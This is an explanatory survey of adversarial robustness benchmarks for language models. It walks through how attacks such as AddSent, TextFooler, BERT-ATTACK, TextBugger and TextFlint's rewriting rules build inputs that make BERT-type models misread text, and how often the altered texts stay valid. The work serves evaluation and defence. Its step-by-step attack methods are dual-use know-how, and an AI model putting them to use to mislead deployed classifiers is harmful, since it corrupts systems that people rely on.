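# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for language models: automatic text transformation and human-written attacks

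## Two ways to make a text that fools a language model

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a set of test inputs altered or written to make a language model answer wrongly, even though a person would still answer correctly. Researchers build these benchmarks because a model can score well on an ordinary test by using shortcuts, such as matching keywords, that fail when the input changes slightly.

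There are two main ways to make a text that fools a language model. A program can alter any number of existing test items by adding typos, synonyms or extra sentences. Or a person can write new items while a live model answers each one, and keep those the model gets wrong. Writing by hand takes longer, requires paying writers and yields fewer examples. Whether those examples are worth the money depends largely on how many from each source are fair tests. Fooling a model here means getting it to make a mistake about what a text says or means. Getting a chatbot to break its own rules is a separate field.

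### From images to text

The idea of adversarial attacks came from image recognition. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library of text attacks, gives the usual example. A classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner, with high confidence, after someone adds a tiny amount of carefully chosen noise. People cannot see the noise, so the altered photograph still clearly shows a pig.

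Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of words are never truly indistinguishable. A very small edit can change the meaning of a text, so someone always has to check whether it did. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give two similar sentences that report different events: Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880, and Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. A reading model that confuses Tesla with Tadakatsu makes a mistake that Jia and Liang call overstability. The image classifier made the opposite mistake, oversensitivity, when it treated two pictures of the same thing as different.

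An attack that alters a text must leave the correct answer unchanged. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has made or chosen so that a model answers wrongly while a person would still answer correctly. Its *label* is the answer recorded for it, and the *target model* is the model the attacker tries to fool.

Preserving a text's correct answer is different from preserving its meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but makes the old label wrong. Conversely, adding an unrelated sentence to a passage changes what it says but may leave the answer to a question about it unchanged. They therefore define an attack broadly, as a search that starts from an input *x* that the model answers correctly and looks for a changed input *x*′ that meets a goal (usually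 any wrong answer) and satisfies a list of constraints. The constraints may concern meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed, or whether a reader would suspect tampering.

The constraints that matter depend on the attack's purpose. A spammer has to avoid suspicion, but a test question can be clumsy or misspelt and still be fair. Readers often notice the alterations. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts from nine attacks, and they recognised 60.3% of the adversarial examples as computer-altered. This figure measures how natural the texts look, not whether their labels are still correct.

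### Three tasks and a few names

Much of the early work attacked two models, BERT and RoBERTa. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a text encoder that learned from unlabelled text by guessing hidden words and needed only a little further training, or fine-tuning, for each task. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT was badly undertrained and retrained it more effectively. Researchers commonly tested such models on *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine English tasks.

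Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. A fine-tuned BERT correctly labelled the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as unfavourable. When Morris and colleagues ran an attack that changed "film" to "films", the same model labelled the review favourable.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model must decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In an example from Wang and colleagues, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". If the sentences are swapped, the answer is "open", because someone who has never seen a hummingbird at rest may have seen plenty in the air. A model that mostly counts shared words will not distinguish the two orders.

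In extractive question answering, a model reads a passage and a question and must pick out the part of the passage that answers the question. The standard dataset is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for which crowd workers wrote over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity. The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity".

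Longer answers can be partly right, so besides exact matches Rajpurkar and colleagues score the overlap of words. Suppose the recorded answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". The scoring ignores articles, which leaves four words in the recorded answer and two in the model's. Both of the model's words are correct, so precision is 1. They cover two of the four words wanted, so recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines the two:

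F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

An exact-match score would be zero. If a question has several recorded answers, the best match counts. The dataset's score is the average over all questions.

### Success and validity

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong because of the attack. Attackers normally leave out inputs that the model already gets wrong. In a run that TextAttack reports, a sentiment model classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, and the attack then made it misclassify 128 of them. The success rate was 81.5%, and the model's accuracy under attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

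Neither number depends on the *validity* of the 128 altered reviews. An adversarial example is valid if human readers agree that its recorded label is still correct.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on whether its rewordings preserve the correct label. In a hypothetical case, a model classifies 100 reviews correctly, and an attack finds rewordings that flip its answer on 40 of them. The success rate is 40% and accuracy under attack is 60%. Readers then check the 40 and find that in 25 of them the attack replaced a word like "gripping" with one like "baffling". Those reviews are still labelled positive but are now negative, so the model was right to change its answer. If these 25 count as failed attacks, only 15 real errors remain, so the success rate is 15% and accuracy is 85%. The true success rate may be somewhat higher than 15%, since an attack that had to reject those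 25 rewordings would have kept looking for others. In a fixed test set, a model also gets credit on invalid items like these if it ignores the change and repeats the old answer.

Real attacks have had this problem on a similar scale. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler, an automatic attack that swaps words for synonyms, and found that it had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counted as a success because the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. Human judges gave TextFooler's changes an average of 3.28 for preserving meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree". When the researchers tightened the attack's similarity thresholds to fit human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Thresholds that strict probably also reject many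 harmless rewordings, so the drop doesn't show that all the lost examples were invalid. Still, a success rate is clearly weak evidence about a model if no human has checked the examples.

Even ordinary editing makes some test items invalid. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced the passages in question-answering datasets with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only those in which the recorded answer still appeared. Human annotators judged 86% of 210 cases valid, all of them cases where at least one BERT-type model had gone from right to wrong. In the other 14%, the error may reflect a flawed item rather than a weakness in the model.

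### A program's sentence and a crowd's corrections

A *perturbation* is a change to an existing text, and a *transformation* is a rule or program that produces such changes. A program can apply transformations to a whole test set without consulting a model, or it can query a target model and search for a change that makes the model fail. The complete procedure for such a search is an *attack recipe*. A human writer can also write a new text. In *model-in-the-loop collection*, the writer submits an example, sees the model's answer immediately and tries to make it fail. For example, a writer who suspects that a sentiment model relies on single words might submit "a wonderful cure for insomnia", a negative review that contains a positive word. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform built around this method.

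AddSent, Jia and Liang's 2017 attack on SQuAD models, used both a program and people. The people corrected and filtered the program's sentences but did not write their own to fool a model. AddSent leaves the question and the original passage unchanged and adds one sentence to the end of the passage. This sentence should resemble an answer to the question without being one.

AddSent creates a misleading sentence in four steps. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program first replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then looks up a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here "Central Park". Next, it uses about fifty handwritten rules to combine the altered question and fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division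 of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." These statements are often ungrammatical, so five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others remove versions that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the true answer. AddSent tries the remaining versions on the target model and keeps the one that harms its answer most.

One passage in the test names John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The attack adds a sentence saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model of the time answered Elway before the sentence was added and Dean afterward. The attack lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Twelve of those models were not used to develop it.

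The altered passages mostly remained fair. Jia and Liang read 100 failures of one model and found only one added sentence that could pass as an answer to the question, which is very few by the standard of the synonym attacks. Human F1 also dropped, from 92.6 to 79.5, but AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of each item, so it also counts slips that people make anyway. With a single sentence picked at random, human F1 was 89.2. When models failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

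### Access and transfer

Attacks differ in how much access to the target model they require. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute a gradient, which estimates from one pass through the model how much each possible change to the text would raise the model's error (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*). In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to try changes out, which takes more queries.

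Jia and Liang's attacks never used the model's internals, but they differed in how much of its output they needed. AddAny needs the most, because it relies on the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. It searches word by word for a ten-word string of gibberish that need not be grammatical.

| Attack | What it adds to the passage | What it needs from the target model | Average F1, four models (75.7 before) |
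|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | one approved sentence, at random | nothing | about 43 |
| AddSent | the most harmful approved sentence | its answers | 31.3 |
| AddAny | ten words of gibberish | its answer probabilities | 6.7 |

The attack with more access to its target model did more harm to that model but less to others. An adversarial example *transfers* if it was made to fool one model and also fools another. AddAny's gibberish, tuned to a model called BiDAF, cut BiDAF's F1 score to 4.8, but another model, Match-LSTM, still scored 58.4 on the same passages, compared with 71.4 on the originals. AddSent's readable sentences transferred much better, and those chosen to fool BiDAF lowered Match-LSTM's score to 32.7. For a benchmark meant to test many models, transfer matters more than a large effect on one.

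Attacks can transfer to newer generations of models. Wu and colleagues gathered 234 questions on which edited Wikipedia passages had fooled BERT-type models and tested newer models on them. GPT-4o's responses contained a correct answer for 93.2% of the questions with the original passages and 85.9% with the edited ones. However, if about 14% of these items were invalid, as in the sample that the annotators checked, the invalid items alone could account for the seven-point drop.

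### Fixed tests and moving ones

Once published, AddSent's examples formed a *static benchmark*, a test set that no longer changes. Developers can train for such a test. Jia and Liang tried this by adding uncorrected AddSent sentences to BiDAF's training data, and its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, and the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage and to reject the fake answers used in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

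Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, repeated the experiment with ELECTRA-base, a small model of a later generation. AddSent still lowered its exact-match score from 85.5 to 68.9, and training on a mixture with 20% AddSent examples raised the two scores to 90.0 and 88.4. They tested only on AddSent and plain SQuAD, not on a variant like the one that revealed BiDAF's weakness, so the narrow gap may reflect better reading comprehension or just adaptation to AddSent's pattern.

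Static tests also become less useful as models improve. GLUE's creators thought in 2018 that existing methods could not solve it, but Kiela and colleagues note that models had saturated it within a year. They propose a *dynamic benchmark*, which adds examples in rounds, with people writing each round to fool a stronger model. The writers must be paid for every round, and scores from different rounds are not directly comparable.

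## TextAttack: automatic search for word changes that fool a chosen model

TextAttack is an open-source Python library that doesn't need crowd workers to repair its sentences, as AddSent did. A user chooses a model and a set of labelled texts, and the library alters each text until the model's answer changes or it has no more changes to try. Earlier attacks were hard to compare fairly because each came with its own code and their inventors tested them on different models and data. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 of these attacks in *TextAttack* from a shared set of components.

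### The four parts of an attack

Every attack recipe in the library combines a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. The goal function checks whether the model has failed in the intended way. For a sentiment classifier, any wrong label usually counts, while for a translation system the goal may be to change every word of the output. The transformation proposes altered texts, for example by replacing a word with another from a thesaurus. The constraints reject proposals that change too much, such as those that replace an adjective with a noun or alter more than a fifth of the words. The search method chooses which of the remaining proposals to try on the model, and in what order.

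Let *F* be the target model and *x* a text that it labels correctly. The function *G*(*F*, *x*′) equals 1 if the altered text *x*′ achieves the goal, and each constraint *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x*′) equals 1 if *x*′ satisfies it. The attack has to find an *x*′ for which

*G*(*F*, *x*′) = 1 and *C*₁(*x*, *x*′) = *C*₂(*x*, *x*′) = … = *C*ₙ(*x*, *x*′) = 1

This formula does not include the correct label for *x*′. The attack assumes that any text that passes the constraints has the same correct label as *x*, and a program rather than a human reader checks the constraints.

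Trying every combination of changes is rarely possible. Suppose each word has 50 possible replacements. A text with three replaceable words then has 51³ = 132,651 versions, counting the original, and a text with ten has about 10¹⁷. Search methods therefore build the altered text one step at a time. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a comparison of such methods, defines the choices open at each step. If *T*(*x*, *i*) is a text made by swapping the *i*-th word of *x* for a synonym, the search may pick from the set

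perturb(*x*, *i*) = {*T*(*x*, *i*) : *T*(*x*, *i*) satisfies every constraint}

### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only the model's answers and its confidence in them. In an example from the TextAttack paper, a BERT sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler changes "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier rates it as negative with 100% confidence.

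The attack starts by finding the words on which the model relies. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. If *X* is the text, *Y* its correct label, *F*_Y the model's score for that label and *X*∖*w* the text without the word *w*, the importance of *w* is

*I*(*w*) = *F*_Y(*X*) − *F*_Y(*X*∖*w*)

If the deletion changes the model's answer, the attack also adds the rise in the score of the new answer. In an invented example, the positive score is 0.99 and drops to 0.95 without "performance", to 0.97 without "actor" and to 0.40 without "perfect". "Performance" has an importance of 0.04 and "actor" 0.02. Deleting "perfect" turns the answer negative and raises the negative score from 0.01 to 0.60, so the importance of "perfect" is 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18. The attack will try to replace "perfect" first. It doesn't replace "by" or "the", because changing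 such words tends to break the grammar.

Next, TextFooler looks for synonyms. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and measures how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Some embeddings place opposites such as "better" and "worst" close together because they appear in similar sentences. TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms farther apart. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words above a minimum similarity.

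Each candidate must then pass two checks. First, it must be the same part of speech as the original word, so "spotless" can replace "perfect" but "perfection" cannot. Second, the attack uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn the sentences with the original word and with the candidate into one vector each, and drops the candidate if the two vectors are too far apart.

Finally, the attack queries the target model with every remaining version. If any version changes the model's answer, the attack keeps the one closest to the original sentence and stops, as it did with "spotless". If none do, it keeps the replacement that lowers the positive score most and moves on to the next word. For this sentence, the attack tries at most five deletions and 150 replacements, instead of 132,651 combinations.

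The checks are looser than this description suggests. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum word similarity, but according to comments in TextAttack's code for the recipe, their released program used 0.5. TextAttack's sentence check skips any text shorter than 15 words. In longer texts, it compares each new version with the previously altered text rather than the original, so the meaning can drift further with each swap.

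Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, an NLI dataset built from image captions. Much of the drop on film reviews depended on the importance ranking. When the attack changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still got 68.3% of the reviews right. Removing the sentence check had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

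The altered texts transferred poorly between sentiment models. A simpler network correctly labelled 84.1% of the long film reviews that had fooled BERT, not far below its 89.2% on ordinary reviews. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where two older models got only 55–58% of BERT's adversarial examples right. A fixed set of sentiment examples made against one model would be a fairly easy test for another, so a researcher has to run the attack again to measure a new model's weakness to TextFooler.

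### How other attacks differ

TextFooler lists synonyms for a word without using the rest of the sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second copy of BERT to propose replacements. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so it can list words that fit a given position. The attack leaves the original word visible while BERT makes its list, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. On Yelp reviews, BERT-ATTACK changed 4.1% of the words, compared with TextFooler's 12.8%, and reduced the target model's accuracy slightly further (to 5.1%, against 6.6%).

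A replacement word can fit a sentence but change its meaning, and BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove known antonyms. Other odd substitutions remain, such as a published example that changes "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it". They asked three people to label 100 original and 100 altered NLI items. The majority answer was right for 90% of the originals and 70% of the altered items.

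*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) misspells words or replaces them with similar ones. For "foolish", it tries "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly", and keeps whichever lowers the correct label's score most. A model with a fixed vocabulary treats a misspelt word as unknown and loses its content, while a person can still understand it. To save queries on long documents, the attack first submits each sentence to the model on its own, then works through the sentences that contribute most to the document's label. Li and colleagues report that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts.

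Other attacks replace TextFooler's word-by-word search, which never undoes a swap, even if a different one would have combined better with later changes. The genetic attack, which Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), keeps a population of altered texts. TextAttack's version keeps 60 and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the attack favours the texts that bring the model closest to a wrong answer, combines pairs of them and swaps more words. A language model scores how well each new word fits its surroundings, and the attack discards the worst.

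TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's because its constraints were looser, not because its search was better. Morris and colleagues tested the two search methods under identical constraints on 1,000 short film reviews. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the reviews and TextFooler's own search on 91.1%, though the genetic search needed about 3,226 queries per review and TextFooler's only 77. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its recipes directly, because a higher success rate may mean only that a recipe permits worse rewordings.

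SememePSO changes both the source of replacements and the search. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) takes replacements from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word may replace another if some sense of each has the same sememes. HowNet covers words that a thesaurus leaves out, such as proper nouns, so the attack has more possible replacements.

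The search method is particle swarm optimisation, the "PSO" in the name. It runs 60 altered texts side by side and keeps a record of the best version that each has reached and the best that any has reached. In every round, a text may copy words from either. Early rounds favour its own best version, which spreads the search out, and later rounds favour the shared best, which draws the texts together. After copying, the attack may make one more random swap, with probability

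*P* = max(0, 1 − 2*E*/*D*)

where *D* is the number of words in the text and *E* the number that already differ from the original. A text with a tenth of its words changed gets another random swap with probability 0.8, and one with half its words changed gets none. Zang and colleagues report a success rate of 100% against one older type of model on IMDB, a set of long film reviews. The method is slow, however. When Morris and colleagues tested the library's recipes, they cut their IMDB sample from 1,000 reviews to 100, because the genetic and swarm attacks would have taken more than four days on the full sample.

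### What the library measures, and what it contains now

In the paper that introduced TextAttack, Morris and colleagues attacked an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. They trained it on 3,000 examples from SST-2, a set of short film reviews. They also trained a version on adversarial examples from TextFooler, generating new ones as the model changed.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained against TextFooler |
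|---|---|---|
| None | 77.30% | 61.85% |
| HotFlip (word swaps chosen by gradient) | 64.57% | 55.75% |
| Pruthi (a few typing errors) | 59.01% | 52.60% |
| BAE (words proposed by BERT) | 25.51% | 39.36% |
| DeepWordBug (character changes) | 23.46% | 40.09% |
| TextFooler | 2.23% | 29.63% |

TextFooler changed the ordinary model's answer on about 97% of the texts it had labelled correctly. HotFlip was far less effective even though it has access to the model's parameters, probably because its recipe limits how many words it may change. Training against TextFooler helped the model resist the strongest attacks but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews by 15 points. Such training also keeps each review's original label after its words are changed, so it teaches the model to ignore some changes that alter the review's meaning.

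A gentler defence can stop most of these attacks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues trained BERT on texts with randomly swapped words in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). At test time, they made eight randomly reworded copies of each input and added up the model's scores. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 90.5% to 4.4%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews dropped by less than one percentage point. Many of TextFooler's examples evidently work only with one exact wording, and another small change restores the right answer.

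TextAttack is still in use, and its documentation now lists 24 recipes. The additions include CLARE, which can insert and merge words as well as replace them, and an attack that uses invisible characters and letters that look alike. The library also has recipes for French, Spanish and Chinese. Version 0.3.11, released in August 2026, can reword a prompt for a large language model and collect the answers, but this feature does not search for a rewording that makes the model fail.

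TextAttack's maintainers urge users to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of the quality of generated examples, and their own demonstration shows why. In one example, the program changed "take care of my cat offers a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema" to "take care of my cat offerings a pleasantly several slice of asia cinema", even with counter-fitted embeddings and a minimum word similarity of 0.8, which is stricter than TextFooler's.

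### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

To study attack quality, Morris and colleagues randomly sampled 100 successful examples from each pairing of an attack and a dataset. Ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, paid six cents a judgement, saw each original and its altered version side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, on a five-point scale where 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's.

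These ratings are much less favourable than those reported for TextFooler. Jin and colleagues asked two judges whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, and the average for film reviews was 0.91 on a scale where 1 means "similar". The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two passages similar when they share most of their words, even if the few that differ change the meaning.

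They then used human ratings to set the constraints. Workers first rated word pairs, then whole passages that the attack had generated at several levels of sentence similarity. Average ratings reached "agree" at a minimum word similarity of 0.9 and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98. Applying these limits and a grammar checker cut TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

Most of that fall came from the word limit. On short film reviews, the strict attack succeeded 10.6% of the time. Its success rate rose to 52.9% without the word limit, 28.7% without the sentence limit, and 11.6% without the grammar checker. The conclusion that BERT resists synonym attacks therefore depends heavily on setting the word limit at 0.9. Hauser and colleagues found that raters accepted some swaps well below that level.

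Hauser and colleagues nonetheless reached a harsher verdict on the attacks themselves. They asked crowd workers about single word swaps in context, on a seven-point scale, and counted a swap as valid if its average rating was above 5, or "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps passed, along with 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues required every change to be valid. If *q* is the share of valid swaps and *p*(*i*) the share of attacks that change *i* words, then

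P(valid attack) ≈ Σ *p*(*i*) *q*ⁱ

With *q* = 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, but one that changes three is valid only 1.4% of the time. Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96–99% of successful examples across four attacks do not preserve meaning. Their formula wrongly treats swaps in the same text as independent, but they argue that this makes the estimate overstate how often the attacks are valid.

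### Do they keep their label?

An altered text is a fair test item only if its correct label stays the same, though its exact meaning may change. To test whether labels survived, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran TextAttack's word-level recipes on three sets of English reviews in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. Their 378 participants labelled altered and original texts as positive or negative without seeing the other version. They chose the recorded label for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals.

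The 28% error rate on altered texts overstates the damage, because people also disagreed with the recorded label on 11% of the originals. The alterations account for at most the remaining 17 points, and perhaps fewer, since a review that is easy to flip may already have been ambiguous. On the other hand, a reader who cannot understand a text will still guess its label correctly about half the time.

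The average also hides large differences between attacks. Grouping the results by where each attack gets its replacement words brings out a pattern:

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Texts given the recorded label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA (genetic) | counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | counter-fitted embeddings | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 2.47 |
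| FGA (faster genetic attack) | counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet, a thesaurus | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| SememePSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | language model | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 1.70 |

The four attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings scored about as well as the original texts, with no statistically significant difference. The other five scored significantly worse, and the labels of BAE's and CLARE's texts were little better than chance. A plausible reason is that counter-fitting keeps antonyms apart, while a language model proposes words that fit the context, and "terrible" fits most sentences that contain "wonderful". The attacks also differ in other ways, so the source of replacement words may not explain the whole gap.

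These results weaken the case against TextFooler. All three groups of raters found that its rewordings rarely preserve the exact meaning of a review, but they usually leave a favourable review favourable. Its true success rate on sentiment is probably well above the 5–15% that remained under the strictest constraints. For BAE and CLARE, a reported success is almost no evidence about the model until someone has read the text.

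The survey covered only sentiment, in texts of up to 50 words, and word changes alter the correct answer more easily in other tasks. Jin and colleagues found that people's labels before and after TextFooler's changes matched for 92% of film reviews but only 85% of SNLI items. In their example, a premise about a running kid in a red hat entails the sentence "a kid is running". If the attack changes "kid" to the closely related word "girl", the sentence still reads well, but the correct answer becomes "neutral", SNLI's label for a sentence that the premise neither entails nor contradicts.

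## TextFlint: rules that rewrite a whole test set

A TextAttack search tailors its examples to the model it attacks, so it has to start again for each new model. TextFlint, a toolkit from Fudan University, mainly uses fixed rules such as "misspell a word" or "replace a word with a synonym". It applies a rule to a whole test set and saves the result as a new test set that works for any model. In *TextFlint*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) turned 24 standard datasets into 6,903 rewritten ones this way.

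### Rewriting without a target model

A TextFlint transformation *T* takes a text *x* with label *y* and returns a new text and label:

(*x*, *y*) → (*T*(*x*), *y*′)

The rule also fixes the new label *y*′, which is usually the same as *y*. The target model *F*, which decides when a TextAttack search succeeds, plays no part here. It comes in only afterwards, when a researcher compares its scores on the two versions of the test set:

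loss = accuracy of *F* on the original texts − accuracy of *F* on the rewritten texts

This loss measures the effect of a typical change on a model, while an attack's success rate reflects the worst change the search can find. Suppose a review has 50 possible one-letter typos, and only one of them changes a model's answer. An attack that tries all 50 will find it, but a random typo will hit on it only 2% of the time. A model that loses little accuracy on TextFlint's typos could therefore still be easy to attack.

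Applying the same rules to a whole test set makes the comparison between models fair, because every model answers the same questions and none were chosen to exploit a particular model. The test also takes little compute, because each model answers each rewritten text only once, whereas a search attack queries it many times per text.

### From dataset to report

A TextFlint user supplies a dataset, a configuration file listing the changes to make and, optionally, a model to test. The toolkit converts the data to a common format, generates the new texts and scores their quality. It then runs the model on the original and changed texts and produces a report that groups drops in the model's performance by the aspect of language involved, such as word forms or sentence structure.

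The original release had 20 general transformations, which suit most tasks, and 60 for particular tasks. They covered 12 tasks in English and Chinese, and users could chain transformations together. TextFlint also includes 16 attack recipes based on TextAttack's. Unlike the transformations, these query the target model.

A further tool, the *subpopulation*, selects part of an existing test set, such as the longest 20% of the texts, without changing any text. A researcher can then see whether the model does worse on that part. The first release could select by length, fluency, gendered words and the presence of certain phrases. The page that accompanies the code, TextFlint's *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, now lists eight subpopulations and 13 tasks.

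NLI scores differed only slightly between subpopulations. On MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, eight models averaged 88.1% on the shortest fifth of the items and 85.3% on the longest fifth. They scored 86.0% on items with male pronouns and 88.0% on items with female pronouns.

To check the quality of new texts, TextFlint calculates several automatic scores. One is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2. For a text of *N* words, where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th word after reading the words before it, perplexity is

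exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ))

Garbled text usually has high perplexity. The other scores compare the new text with the old one. They measure the share of words replaced, the number of characters edited, the overlap of word sequences (BLEU) and the similarity of the two sentences' vectors, which are produced by the same encoder TextFooler uses.

Such scores, like TextFooler's constraints, can miss a change of label. A rule that changes "He loves NLP" to "He likes NLP" edits two letters, and a faulty rule that changes it to "He hates NLP" edits three. Both rules replace one of the three words and produce a fluent sentence.

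### Four rewritings

TextFlint changes characters, words or whole sentences. At the character level, the rule Typos inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces single letters. It turns the restaurant review "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" into "Tatsy burgers, and cripsy fries". Related rules imitate keyboard slips ("worf" for "word") and errors in scanned text ("l1ke" for "like"). The label stays the same, since a reader can easily see what the writer meant.

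SwapSyn replaces a word with a synonym from a thesaurus or a set of word embeddings. It works like one step of TextFooler, but it doesn't search for the most harmful swap.

A sentence-level rule, BackTrans, translates a text into another language and back, which usually gives a paraphrase. Another, TwitterType, makes a text look like a social media post, for instance by adding a username before "I love NLP" and a link after it.

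In the fourth example, the label is meant to change. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model must judge the writer's opinion of one thing, such as the burgers in the review above. RevTgt ("reverse target") changes the review to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" and the label for burgers from positive to negative. A second rule, RevNon, reverses the opinion of everything else, giving "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", and keeps the positive label. A model that judges only the overall tone of a review will struggle to get both right.

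Whether a rule is safe depends on the task, so someone has to decide which tasks each rule suits. SwapMultiPOS turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". This ruins the meaning, but it is a fair test of part-of-speech tagging because "imponderable" is still clearly a noun.

### How much accuracy the models lost

Gui and colleagues ran over 67,000 evaluations on 95 models and commercial systems, about 700 each. The table shows average scores for a mild and a severe transformation in each of four tasks. The second task, named entity recognition, is finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

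| Task (models tested) | Transformation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect sentiment (10) | RevNon: reverse opinions of other aspects | 87.8 | 67.7 |
| | RevTgt: reverse the opinion of the target | 86.8 | 31.2 |
| Named entities (10) | ConcatSent: join several texts together | 91.1 | 89.5 |
| | OOV: swap names for unfamiliar ones | 91.1 | 64.3 |
| Question answering (10) | ModifyPos: move the answer within the passage | 83.7 | 82.6 |
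| | AddSentDiverse: add a distracting sentence | 83.1 | 32.5 |
| NLI (8) | SwapSyn: replace words with synonyms | 87.2 | 80.7 |
| | NumWord: change the numbers | 86.0 | 50.6 |

*Scores are accuracy for aspect sentiment and NLI, and F1 for the other two tasks.*

Rules written for a particular task lowered models' scores the most. General changes such as synonym swaps had less effect, probably because they rarely change what makes a task difficult. AddSentDiverse, a variant of AddSent, lowered scores about as much as AddSent had in 2017, although several of the models were newer and much better at ordinary questions.

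The abstract states that BERT lost more than 50% of its accuracy on tasks including NLI, but the NLI losses reported in the paper are smaller. BERT's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 49.2% when the numbers changed and to 44.3% when synonym swaps were added, a relative loss of 47%. On restaurant reviews, its accuracy fell by more than half, from 90.4% to 37.2% under RevTgt.

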